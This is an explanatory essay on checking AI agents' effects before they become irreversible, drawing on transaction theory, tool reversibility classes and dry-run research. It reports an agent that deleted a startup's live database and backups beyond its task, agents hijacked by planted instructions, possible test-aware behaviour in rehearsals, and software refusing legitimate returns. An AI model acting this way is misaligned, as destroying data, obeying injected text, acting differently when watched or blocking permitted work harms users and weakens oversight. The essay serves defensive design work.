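# Making the effects of AI agents' tasks inspectable before they become irreversible

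## Why long AI tasks need checking before their effects are final

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which are programs that let the model read or change systems outside itself. Some of these requests, known as tool calls, only read, such as opening a file or searching a database. Others have effects, which are changes outside the agent's own context (the text the model works from), such as an edited file, a payment or a sent message. Engineers have several ways to let someone examine a task's effects before they become permanent. A dry run shows the changes without making them. A staging environment is a separate copy of the real system where the agent can make the changes first. An outbox holds outgoing messages and payments in a queue, and a sign-off step makes the agent wait for an authorised person's decision. Much of the thinking behind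 these methods comes from database research done decades before AI agents existed.

A company might tell an agent to close 1,200 dormant customer accounts. The agent would have to export the customers' records, refund their remaining balances, delete the accounts and email the customers. If it handled each account separately, it would take 4,800 actions.

Fairly long tasks are no longer unusual for AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that its coding agent, Claude Code, worked for a median of about 45 seconds at a stretch, but the longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI measures tasks by the time a person would need. According to its own figures, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*,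 by October 2026 its agents could finish 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four- to eight-hour ones, up from 13%.

### Why looking at the finished result is not enough

People usually check delegated work after it is finished. This is sensible for a report or a draft program, because nothing depends on the draft until somebody accepts it. But when an agent acts on live systems, its actions may already have affected other people by the time it reports that it has finished.

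Some of the harm will not be visible at that point. OpenAI found that apparently complete assignments can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction, according to TechRadar. In the account closures, a customex whom the agent wrongly counted as dormant may not try to log in for months, and meanwhile other people and programs go on using the altered data. *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery* (Haerder and Reuter, 1983) describes what happens when provisional data is withdrawn after others have based decisions on it. Someone has to tell them that their input has disappeared, and they have to decide whether to throw away their own work, which may affect others in turn. A record of who relied on what could help trace these effects, but the database researcher Jim Gray, in *The Transaction Concept* (1981), cited a finding by Graham Wood at the University of Newcastle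 that such dependency information grows exponentially.

Steps that each look harmless can also cause harm in combination. Writing the customers' records to a file is part of the instruction, and copying that file to a shared folder so that the finance department can work out the refunds is reasonable. But if outside contractors can open the folder, the company has leaked the personal data of 1,200 people. The end state does not reveal the leak, because it shows only that the accounts are closed, the balances are zero and the customers know about the closures. Checking each tool call by itself does not help much either. *Cordon* (2026), a paper on a runtime (the software that carries out an agent's tool calls), criticizes this approach because a record of isolated calls leaves the relationships between them implicit.

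Some damage cannot be repaired after a task ends. In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* relays the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume. According to the explanation the model generated afterwards, which is not a reliable record of its reasons, it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The cloud provider, Railway, carried out the deletion in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The backups were on the same volume, so they were deleted too. PocketOS had a usable copy that was three months old, and it reconstructed more recent bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation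 emails. Some rental firms could not find records for people who had come to collect their cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. A reviewer who inspected the result would have seen the error at once but could have done little about it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a similar loss, of months of work on a finished season.

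Such actions are a small share of tool calls. Anthropic used its own model to classify 998,481 calls and judged 0.8% of them irreversible, giving an email to a customer as the example. The chance of at least one irreversible call is higher over a whole task. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task of 100 calls would have about a 55% chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of including at least one, and a task of 500 calls about a 98% chance. The actual chance depends on the kind of work. Nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's data came from software engineering, where version control makes many edits easy to reverse, whereas a quarter of the 4,800 actions in the account closures are emails.

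### Moving the check to the moment before the commit

People supervise a smaller share of an AI agent's tool calls as tasks get harder, though a company could have someone approve every call. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic thinks one likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

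The alternative is to check the work before each commit, the moment when an effect becomes durable or visible to others. Until then, the agent can freely prepare, revise and discard effects, and a reviewer can look at many of them together. The aim is checkability, which means a reviewer should be able to tell whether the work follows its instructions while there is still time to act. Timing matters most when the commit is also a point of no return, after which nobody the task's owner can call on is able to restore the earlier state.

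There are two remedies for other commits. Rollback returns a system to its recorded earlier state. Compensation offsets an effect with a new action but doesn't erase it. For example, if the company charges a customer by mistake and then refunds the money, both the charge and the refund stay on the statement.

All this assumes there is a moment to check, and many agent systems have none. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomix* that common software for running agents treats an effect as settled as soon as the tool returns. Each call is therefore committed separately, without anyone deciding that it should be. A fault halfway through can leave partial effects, writes based on outdated data, and messages that no one can take back. In the account closures, it might leave 700 accounts deleted, 500 untouched, and 1,200 customers with an email saying their account is closed.

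### The four guarantees of a database transaction

Database engineers long ago faced the problem of half-finished work on a smaller scale. They handled it with transactions, groups of operations that the database treats as one. The standard example is a money transfer, which subtracts a sum from one account, adds it to another and records the change in a history. Without a transaction, a crash after the subtraction but before the addition would make the money vanish. Haerder and Reuter named the four properties a transaction needs to prevent such failures, now usually abbreviated as ACID.

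Atomicity means that either every operation in a transaction takes effect or none does. Consistency means that the data follows the database's rules after a transaction completes. Isolation hides the unfinished work of one transaction from others that run at the same time. Durability means that once a transaction has committed, its results survive any later malfunction.

Consistency guarantees only that a transaction satisfies the rules the database's designers wrote, such as that no balance may fall below zero. A refund to the wrong customer can satisfy all of them. Haerder and Reuter treat each completed transaction as correct by definition, so durability protects mistaken commits too. They add that only a "countertransaction" can remove the effects of a transaction that contained faulty data.

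This was tolerable while people wrote and tested the programs that submitted the transactions. *Mnemosyne* (2026), which describes a transaction system for AI-generated workflows, argues that work generated by a language model also needs protection before the system accepts it, because ACID protects work after acceptance and relies on the author being trusted. One of its rules is therefore that a model may propose changes but never commit them itself.

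### Gray's "real" actions

Gray traced the transaction to contract law. The parties negotiate until a signature or handshake binds them. After that, they can adjust a bad deal only by making another. Similarly, a computer transaction either commits and its effects last, or aborts and none of them survive.

Some actions do not fit this scheme, so Gray sorted actions into three kinds. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing. Protected actions, such as ordinary database updates, can and must be undone by the system if the transaction aborts. Real actions cannot be undone once they have happened. His examples were operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings, and the commit itself. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, he gave the examples of drilling a hole in metal and firing a missile, and said that one can at most compensate for such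 actions.

The system performs a protected action at once and logs the old and new values, so that it can work backwards through the log to undo the action if the transaction aborts. Gray compared the log to the string that Theseus followed back out of the Labyrinth. A real action can't be undone, so the system at first writes only the log entry and performs the action when the transaction commits. Each deferred action carries an identifier, such as a sequence number, so that a system that crashes partway through can restart without dispensing the same cash twice. An agent's outbox is also based on deferring real actions.

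Gray thought that his account "crumbles" in the case of a travel agent who books flights, a car and a hotel. The customer regards the whole trip as one transaction, but for the airline or the hotel each booking is a complete transaction, which the agent can cancel but cannot abort. Gray proposed that every step should record, as it runs, which action would compensate for it, so that the system can run the compensations if the trip falls through (database researchers later called a chain of such steps a saga). If all else failed, the compensation might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this". The proposal gives up atomicity, because outsiders see the bookings before the whole trip is settled. Duration was also a problem, because a trip can take weeks to arrange, while the airline and bank transactions of 1981 lasted a second or two.

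An AI agent that closes accounts through a payment provider and an email service resembles the travel agent far more than the bank.

### Carrying the guarantees over to agents

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) restates the four guarantees for this setting. It defines an agentic transaction as a bounded sequence of steps in pursuit of a task. Each step consists of the model's context, its action with a tool, and the environment's feedback. The transaction commits only if the execution satisfies the task's conditions and preserves every "semantic invariant" (a condition on the meaning of the work that must continue to hold). Otherwise the system rolls back the intermediate effects or compensates for them.

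Atomicity now covers model calls, document edits and outside actions together, and none of their effects may show until the required operations and checks have succeeded. Consistency requires the committed outcome to meet the task's conditions as well as the database's rules, and to have evidence behind it, even though an agent may take different steps each time it runs. Of the four guarantees, consistency bears most directly on whether an agent followed its instructions, and Sun and colleagues list divergence between the user's intent and the committed outcome among the failures it should exclude. Isolation has to keep parallel agents from spoiling one another's work through shared prompts, memory and files. Durability extends to the evidence and the recovery information, so that an auditor can still reconstruct what happened once the model's context is gone.

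The definition is too strong in one respect. Sun and colleagues want rollback or compensation to leave no invalid side effects, but sending an apology does not remove the first email from the customer's inbox. Their more detailed statement of atomicity covers only "recoverable" effects, which reintroduces Gray's distinction.

Their experiment did not test this part of the definition, since it involved no payments or messages. They built a data-analysis agent that works in cycles of exploration, execution and validation and discards attempts that fail validation. They ran it on KramaBench, a benchmark of 104 data-science tasks over 1,700 files. With the same underlying model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, their agent scored 74.6% and Claude Code 64.0%, but their agent averaged 22.8 coding steps per task, compared with 9.4 for Claude Code. When they let failed attempts write to the agent's workspace and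 memory in one of the benchmark's six domains, the score there fell from 90.0% to 78.3%. Validation before commit thus seems to improve the work itself, at least for data analysis on this one benchmark.

### What a reviewer needs to know about the 1,200 accounts

The four kinds of action in the account closures call for different facts before each commit.

| Action | Effect | Facts the reviewer needs beforehand |
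|---|---|---|
| Export the records | A new file of personal data | Which accounts are on the list, and by what test of dormancy; whether the file opens and holds all 1,200 records; who can read it |
| Refund the balances | Money leaves the company | The amount and destination for each account, and the total; any payments still pending; whether an earlier attempt has already paid |
| Delete the accounts | Records disappear from the live database | Whether the export is complete and the refunds have arrived; any recent login, open dispute or legal duty to keep the record; what else the command would delete, and where the backups are |
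| Email the customers | 1,200 people receive a message | The final text and list of recipients; whether the message is true of each of them |

Few of these facts appear in the agent's commands. At PocketOS, a reviewer who saw only a request to delete a staging volume might well have approved it. The reviewer would also have needed to know what the volume held. Refunds pose a similar problem. *Mnemosyne* describes a retried payment that commits twice, where the second request can look identical to a legitimate first one unless the reviewer also sees the payment record.

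The facts also go out of date. A customer may log in an hour after the reviewer has approved the list, so the approval no longer fits the account. This is called drift, which is any change in the real system, the evidence or the authority between the check and the commit. Longer tasks leave more time for drift to occur.

Someone also has to decide the order of the actions. Deletion may destroy the payment details that a failed refund would need, so the refunds should settle first. Gray's rule for real actions would put the emails last, so that the agent reports only what has happened. But a customer who learns of the closure afterwards has no chance to object before the account is deleted. The company could send two emails, a warning before deletion and a confirmation afterwards. The instruction mentions only one, so the person who gave it should decide whether to send both before the agent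 deletes anything.

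## Which actions can be undone and which cannot

The bank programmers of Gray's time knew in advance that dispensing cash was a real action. An AI agent chooses its actions as it goes, from tools that other people wrote, so someone has to work out beforehand what each tool can change and whether the change can be undone. The methods for previewing, holding back or approving actions all depend on this classification. If someone wrongly labels an irreversible action as harmless, the agent will carry it out without a check.

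### Four classes and the idea of an inverse

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide an agent's state into two parts. The epistemic state is the agent's context and beliefs, which software can always roll back by cutting the context short. The world state is what the agent has changed outside itself, and only some of that can go back to how it was. They put every action *a* into one of four classes according to its effect on the world state:

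- **Idempotent (I).** The action changes nothing, like reading a file or querying a database.
- **Reversible (R).** The action has an inverse, *a*⁻¹, so that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. In symbols, exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id, where id is the operation that changes nothing. Deleting a file is the inverse of creating it.
- **Compensable (K).** There is no exact inverse, but a further action leaves the world in a state that is acceptable under the current instructions. Examples are cancelling a ticket for a fee or sending a correction after an email.
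- **Irreversible (X).** No compensation exists, or it costs too much. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

The name "idempotent" is misleading. It normally describes an operation that has the same effect whether it is done once or twice, and Zhai and colleagues also state this as an equation. Marking an account as closed would satisfy the equation, even though it changes the account. The class therefore depends on the stricter condition they give in words, that the action does not change the world state.

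By definition, the classes determine how hard it is to change course partway through a task. If the user revises the instructions and an earlier action conflicts with them, fixing that action takes no extra work in class I and requires the inverse action in class R. In class K the fix always involves some loss, and in class X the agent can no longer satisfy the new instructions in full. A better model can't make changing course easier once the action has happened. Developers can make it easier by giving the agent different tools, such as a cancellation function, or by moving the irreversible steps later.

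Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio for a whole task *T*:

ρ(*T*) = (number of available tools in classes I and R) ÷ (number of available tools)

One can calculate the ratio before the task starts, but it counts tools and does not reflect how often the agent calls them. Suppose the agent that closes the 1,200 accounts has one tool for each of its four actions, and only the export is reversible. The ratio is 0.25. If the company adds ten lookup tools, the ratio rises to 11/14, or about 0.79, but the agent still sends 1,200 emails.

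They tested the idea with simulated tools on tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event. Just after its first compensable or irreversible action, the agent received a new instruction that contradicted that action. Their method finds the earliest such action that conflicts with the new instruction, returns to the point before it, compensates and makes a new plan. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3, and a separate instance of the same model rated the results 3.07 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.17 when the agent undid everything and started again. The method discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for a full restart.

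The ratio predicted quality only roughly. The method's average score fell from 3.70 at a ratio of 1 to 3.06 at 0.75 and 2.84 at 0.5, then rose slightly to 2.92 at 0.25. At the two lowest ratios, an agent that followed the new instruction without undoing anything scored at least as well as the method.

### Five classes and three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a finer scale for deciding when an agent may act alone.

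| Class | What recovery would take | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside has changed | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can bring back the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort; this class also covers changes to access, credentials, availability and physical objects | Ask each time |
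| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act without explicit authorisation |

Three conditions must hold for an action to be undone exactly. There must be a full record of the earlier state. The actor must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A detailed log may satisfy the first condition but neither of the others. At PocketOS, the agent's deletion failed the first condition because the recent backups were on the volume it deleted. If a good backup had existed but only a database administrator could have restored it, the deletion would have failed the second condition and belonged in R3.

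The classifier, the program that assigns the classes, is cautious by default. An action with several effects gets the highest class that applies to any of them, and an unknown tool gets R4. If a company records its reason, it may lower the class of any action except a disclosure. For example, the reason may be that the company saves a copy of a private file before each edit, in which case the software must confirm that the copy exists before the edit goes ahead.

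### Why disclosure is irreversible

The two schemes disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues classify a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which covers agents that operate graphical interfaces, similarly treats a cancellation message as compensation for a mistaken notification. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message, because the readers may still know what it said.

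Which view fits better depends on the email's content. A correction repairs most of the damage from a wrong meeting time, but it doesn't help a customer whose bank details have gone to a stranger. A single label on the email tool has to cover both cases, so R4 is the safer default, though somebody then has to approve even trivial messages.

Many changes also send notifications as a by-product. Deleting an account, for example, might trigger an automatic goodbye message that nobody on the task knew about. Waghmare and Sufi classify such changes by whether the change itself is recoverable, and they acknowledge the need for clearer guidance on telling these cases apart from intended disclosure.

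### Labelling 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to tools. They drafted the labels with AI assistance and based each one on the tool's broadest effect. They put 333 tools (62.1%) in R0, 31 (5.8%) in R1, 18 (3.4%) in R2, 39 (7.3%) in R3 and 115 (21.5%) in R4, the irreversible class. R4 therefore contains more than half of the 203 tools that can change something.

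MCP already lets a tool's maker attach hints about whether the tool is read-only, whether it is destructive and whether it reaches the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi could translate these hints into classes for 481 tools, and compared the results with the labels in their own registry. The two differed for 118 tools (24.5%). No combination of hints translates into R2, so the hints cannot express compensation. Ten tools labeled irreversible in the registry came out as R0. For 61 tools, the difference would change whether the agent has to ask for approval. If the agent followed the hints, it would run 20 tools without the approval required under the registry's labels, and would ask for approval for 41 tools that don't need it under those labels.

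The registry's own labels are uncertain too. Sufi reviewed 150 of them and rated 148, leaving out two payment tools for lack of evidence. Only 75 ratings (50.7%) matched the registry, while 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. The review was not an independent check, because Sufi approved AI suggestions in batches for 139 of the ratings. Waghmare and Sufi say that the match rate doesn't measure accuracy, and their planned comparison between three people did not take place.

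The disagreement was greatest for R1, the highest class in which the suggested policy lets an agent change something without asking. Sufi kept one of the registry's 31 restorable tools in that class and moved the other 30 to stricter ones. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might have observed a change and who could reverse it, which a tool's description often doesn't specify.

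### How arguments and circumstances change the class

The same database tool can count dormant accounts or delete them, depending on the command it receives. The classifier therefore has 58 rules that lower a tool's class when the arguments fit a narrow, harmless form. A database command that begins with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, can still call functions that write, so that word alone isn't enough to lower the class. One suggestion in Sufi's review was to rate a browser search tool R0, but the tool has an option that saves the output to a file. The classifier gave the expected answer in all 738 rule checks, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so this shows only that the program follows them.

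Whether an action can be undone depends on the circumstances as much as on the action's arguments. In one set of tests, Waghmare and Sufi edited small text files, sometimes added a later change by someone else, and then tried to undo the first edit. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file worked perfectly if nobody had changed the file since, but otherwise it erased the other person's work every time. A more careful method compared the original, the edited version and the current file. It removed only the unwanted edit when the later change was in another paragraph, and left the file as it was when both changes were on the same line. If the software couldn't save a copy beforehand, the edit counted as R4 and did not go ahead.

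They found similar exceptions in Git, a system that records versions of files, and SQLite, a small database. They ran 16 scenarios with six tools, using two text samples for each. Undoing an ordinary saved change in Git restored everything they measured. During an unfinished merge of two versions, the same procedure restored the files but lost the markers showing a merge was under way. If a colleague had saved a change after the agent's, the procedure removed the colleague's change and kept the agent's.

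In SQLite, the obvious way to undo creating a table is to delete it. When somebody had added a row in the meantime, deleting the table destroyed that row too. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a check that only compared the two states would have reported success. The tool for changing data also committed each change before it returned, so a later rollback command had nothing to reverse. The testers could restore the old values if they had saved them and nobody had changed the same row since.

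Even closing a browser tab can be fully undone in some cases but not in others. In the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but in Safari it did not. Unsaved text in a rich text editor was lost in all three.

These tests used small artificial examples chosen to probe particular claims, and the changes happened one after another. The results do not show how often recovery works in practice. The test software, not the classifier, made the backups and carried out the recovery.

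### Harmless steps that add up to a disclosure

Reading a customer's record changes nothing, and neither does fetching a public web page. But an agent that does both can leak data, because it can put what it has read into the web address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi built a "session guard" for such sequences. Once an agent has read data, the guard raises to R4 any later call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list.

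The guard was tested on records of 2,158 runs from two public benchmarks, all with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model released in early 2025. Of these runs, 949 contained planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. The attack succeeded in 47, and 29 of those successes could be traced to a particular action. The guard would have paused all 29. A simple rule requiring approval before every write would have paused 18, and a rule requiring it only before high-severity actions would have paused nine.

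The guard's 11 additional cases all depend on treating web access as a possible leak. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web visits as ordinary reading, the total fell back to 18. They therefore do not claim that the guard would stop all attacks.

The guard did not reduce interruptions either. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule about writes. The agent had originally succeeded in 770 of those runs, and only 119 of these would have finished without a pause. Saving copies of files beforehand would have removed just one pause from the harmless runs, because few calls qualified. Since the replay used old records, it can't show what the agent or the user would have done after a pause, or whether the guard would have prevented any harm.

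### Looking for a way back before acting

A fixed label describes what recovery usually takes. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a specific sequence of recovery steps each time an agent proposes a change.

People first write down how to reverse each tool's effects. A tool may have an exact inverse, be able to undo its own effect under a stated condition, or have a compensating action that leaves some loss. Otherwise, the entry records that the tool uses something up for good or has an effect outside the system, such as sending an email. Before a call runs, the software reconstructs the current state from the database and the agent's earlier calls. It then works backwards through the proposed actions, looking for a valid way to undo each one.

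Every recovery step gets a score between 0 and 1. For an exact inverse, this is the confidence that the person who wrote the entry assigned to it. For a compensation, it is

confidence × (1 − loss)

and an irreversible effect scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the software refuses the call if that is below 0.80. Thus a compensation with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2 scores 0.72, and the call doesn't run even if every other step scores 1.

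Kang and colleagues tested this with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service, attempting 150 runs for each combination of model and service. Average task reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. Retail results mostly got worse, by up to 0.24 points, plausibly because the software refused returns and exchanges, which customers are often entitled to request.

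It is also unclear whether the search for a recovery sequence caused the airline gains. In a separate test with one model, Kang and colleagues allowed only exact inverses. The airline tools have none, since rebooking a cancelled flight creates a new reservation number, so the software refused nearly every change. The gain was still 0.087, about the same as the full method's 0.080. The software never carried out the recovery sequences it found, so nobody knows how many would have worked. Task reward also doesn't directly measure how much harm the software prevented.

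The retail results suggest that irreversibility alone is a poor reason to refuse an action. The company in the running example wants the agent to delete accounts and send emails. Under *POLAR*'s logic, the emails would score 0, and so would the deletions if the accounts could not be restored. The agent would then have to refuse a legitimate task. Classifying actions is more useful for deciding where to check whether somebody asked for them.

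### Why a small share of calls can cause most of the harm

Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, while 21.5% of the tools in a registry are. These figures can differ because the registry figure is a share of available tools, each classified by its broadest effect, whereas Anthropic counted the calls agents made, and an agent may read a hundred files for every email it sends. The share of irreversible calls also depends on the kind of work. In the harmless runs that Waghmare and Sufi replayed, mostly from customer service, about 22% of calls (1,904 of 8,761) would have needed approval, though that includes actions that are only costly or difficult to reverse.

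Anthropic randomly sampled calls made through its public API, which lets other companies' software use its models. Its model Claude then classified each call using the instructions and conversation before it. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data, but they checked the classifications against internal data where they could. Claude couldn't always distinguish real actions from simulated ones. Sampling single calls also gives more weight to work with many small steps, such as repeated file edits.

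The greatest weakness of the irreversibility estimate is that Anthropic could not link the calls into whole sessions. It could therefore have counted a leak that arose from several harmless steps as a series of reversible calls. The true share of irreversible actions could be higher than estimated, though simulated actions in the sample could have inflated the estimate.

Even a small share of irreversible calls could account for most of the harm. Suppose 0.8% of calls are irreversible and mistakes are equally likely in all calls. There are then 124 other calls for each irreversible one (0.992 ÷ 0.008), so irreversible mistakes cause more than half of the expected harm if they are, on average, more than 124 times as harmful as other mistakes. If an ordinary mistake takes one minute to fix, that threshold is a little over two hours, which the loss of a live database can easily exceed.

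### Classifying the four account-closure actions

The definitions in the two schemes give the following classes for the account closures.

| Action | Four-class scheme | Five-class scheme | What could change the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export the records | Reversible | R1 in a private folder | Sharing the file with outsiders makes it R4 |
| Refund the balances | Compensable until the payment settles, then irreversible | R2 while the company can cancel the payment, R3 if recovery then depends on the customer | The payment settles, or the customer cannot or will not return the money |
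| Delete the accounts | Irreversible without a backup | R4 without a backup, R3 if an administrator has to restore it | A complete copy that the agent itself can write back could make it R1 |
| Email the customers | Compensable by a correction | R4 | No later action can change it once the message has arrived |

A mistaken refund is harder to offset than a mistaken charge, because the company would have to ask the customer for the money back.

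How far the deletions can be undone depends partly on what the export contains. If it contains everything that the deletion removes, including login details, permissions and links to other records, the agent may be able to restore an account from it. A list of names and balances would not be enough. Restoring the account under a new number would be compensation, as with the rebooked flights. Exact restoration also becomes impossible once a customer has tried to log in and found the account gone, because an outsider has then seen the change.

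## Previewing effects with dry runs

Once a company knows that deleting an account is irreversible, it knows to check the agent's work before that step. The reviewer still has to find out what a particular deletion would remove, which a dry run is supposed to show in advance.

People use "dry run" for three different things. A computed plan is a list of changes that a program later carries out exactly as listed. In a rehearsal, the agent does the task with simulated tools, then does it again with the real ones. A prediction is a model's estimate of what an action would change. All three can look alike to a reviewer, but only a computed plan determines which changes will be made.

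### Plans that a program carries out as written

HashiCorp's Terraform tool sets up servers, networks and databases from a written description of how they should be. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the planning command reads the state of existing objects, compares it with the description, and proposes changes that would make the two match. The output lists and counts these changes before Terraform makes any of them, as in HashiCorp's sample count of "4 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy".

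The user can save the plan to a file and later pass the file to Terraform's apply command, which performs exactly the steps in it. According to HashiCorp's *Command: apply*, Terraform then doesn't ask for confirmation, because it treats passing the file as approval. An agent with permission to run the command could therefore approve its own plan, so the company should reserve that permission for the reviewer or for software that waits for the reviewer's decision.

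If the user doesn't save a Terraform plan, it is only a description of the proposed changes, which HashiCorp calls a speculative plan. The apply command then works out a new plan, which may differ if somebody has changed the system in the meantime. A reviewer who read the speculative plan therefore hasn't necessarily seen the changes that Terraform will make.

A saved plan can still fail in several ways. Users can save time by turning off the step that reads the current state, but the plan may then be incomplete or wrong. Some values, such as a new server's identifier, do not exist until the change happens, so the plan shows them as "known after apply". The apply command can also fail partway through, and HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* warns that Terraform does not automatically roll back completed steps. The plan therefore fixes which changes Terraform will attempt, but does not guarantee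 that either all or none of them will take effect.

A similar method works for a database. Suppose the company counts an account as dormant if nobody has logged in for two years. A program can run this rule as a read-only query and save the matching account numbers. After the reviewer approves the list, the program deletes those accounts by number. If it ran the rule again instead, it might also delete unreviewed accounts that had passed the two-year mark overnight. Someone may still log in to a listed account after the list is saved, so the program needs to check each account again before it commits the deletion.

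In both cases the evidence is strong because no model makes a choice after the approval. The agent may have guessed a lot while writing the plan, but the reviewer can examine the finished plan, and the program carries out that plan. The evidence covers only the listed changes. An automatic goodbye message, for instance, won't appear in the plan unless somebody has programmed the planning software to include it.

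### When the agent carries out its own plan

Many agents also write a plan before they start, but then carry it out themselves and choose each action as they go. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such agents follow their plans. It tested three models on four benchmarks that cover web browsing, software repair and simulated household tasks. The agent had its own plan in its context, and a rule-based program checked whether the agent had carried out every checkable step in the planned order.

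The agents kept to the plan in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. They kept to longer plans less often, with a range of 13% to 69% for plans of four or five steps and 0% to 33% for plans of more than ten, although some of these groups contained few plans. The average plan had between five and eight steps, far fewer than the 4,800 actions in the account closures. Stronger models were available in 2026 and may keep to their plans more often.

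The check also allowed extra actions between the planned steps, so an agent that did everything on its list but emailed the customer records to a stranger along the way would have passed. These figures are therefore too optimistic for a reviewer who wants to know a task's effects.

An agent is sometimes right to leave its plan, since it may learn something halfway through that makes the plan unsuitable. But enforcing the plan's structure helped in these tests. Oota and colleagues built separate programs for different kinds of plan, such as a fixed list or a set of subgoals. The success rate rose from 0.48 to 0.92 on the household tasks and from 0.36 to 0.44 on software repair when agents used these programs instead of only having the plan in their context.

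Some of this wouldn't work on live systems. The planning method that did best on the household tasks has the agent carry out several candidate plans separately, then picks the one with the best outcome. A company can't do that with real refunds, because it can't issue several sets and then keep only the best one.

### From ToolEmu to rehearsals before the real task

A dry run needs tools that respond without affecting real systems. ToolEmu, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023 and published in 2024, used a language model to produce the tools' responses. This let researchers look for dangerous behaviour without building a working version of every tool or putting real accounts at risk, but the model may invent a response that the real tool would never give.

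Later simulators have tried to base their responses on data, recordings or code. *SynthTools* (2025) still uses a language model, but gives it data about the current state of the task and has another model judge thousands of its responses. *Firefly* (2026) records the outputs of real services and replays them. It retrieves recorded calls similar to the agent's and returns an error if none of them has the same meaning. Of the responses that reached the agent, 78.9% were byte-for-byte identical to a recorded output. In *MCP-Persona* (2026), the simulated tools are program code. To compare them fairly with the real tools, the developers started each simulation from a reconstruction of the state before the recorded call. The simulated responses scored about three times as high as a baseline's on two measures of textual similarity.

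Much of this work serves to train or evaluate agents. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, instead use a simulator just before a real task. The process has five steps:

1. The agent receives the user's request and proposes a tool call.
2. The software checks the call. Fixed rules catch errors of form, such as a missing argument, and a language model looks for errors of meaning, such as a company's name where the tool needs its stock symbol.
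3. If the call passes, a model writes a plausible response and updates a short description of the task's state.
4. When the agent has finished, another model compares this state with the request. If something is missing, the agent tries again from the original starting state.
5. Once an attempt succeeds, the software adds its sequence of calls to the user's request as guidance, and the agent does the task again with the real tools.

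On BFCLv3, a benchmark of tool use, the rehearsal raised GPT-4o's score from 76.93% to 84.62% and Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 79.97% to 85.19%. The "real" tools in these tests were part of the benchmarks, so the results don't show how well the simulator matches a commercial payment service.

Errors can get past each of the checks. The software caught every error of form but only 63% to 71% of the errors of meaning, depending on the model that did the checking. When Zhang and colleagues tested the final judgement on simulated runs, it recognised 87.5% of failed attempts and passed the rest as successes. If no attempt succeeds within the allowed number of tries, the agent goes ahead with the real task without guidance. That makes sense for a method meant to raise scores, but a company that wanted a safeguard would have to make the agent stop instead.

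Even a perfect rehearsal would give the reviewer weaker evidence than a saved plan, because the agent makes its choices again in the real run. A real tool may return something unexpected, or the model may choose differently even though nothing has changed. The agent might also behave differently in the rehearsal if it recognised that it was being tested. The company could avoid the repeated choices by saving the calls from the rehearsal and having a program run them unchanged. This would produce a computed plan, but one based on simulated responses, so the company would first have to remove any account number or balance that the simulator had made up.

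### What Nubank's simulations caught and missed

The digital bank Nubank screens new versions of its customer service agents in simulated conversations, as Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) describe in *Screen Before You Serve*. The agents help customers with tasks such as replacing a payment card. A model writes the customer's messages. When the agent calls a tool, the simulator intercepts the call and, without using a database, makes up a result that fits the tool's format and the earlier results in the same conversation.

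Because a batch of 100 simulated conversations took less than ten minutes on average to generate, Nubank could test 29 configurations in more than 16,000 conversations. The screening caught failed tool calls and a model server that lacked the parser, the component that turns the model's text into tool calls. One candidate model failed a check on retrieving information in 35.2% of simulated conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model in use. After the developers reduced these failures by revising the prompt, Nubank tried the new model on real customers. The share of sessions in which customers finished without asking for a person rose by 8.82 percentage points.

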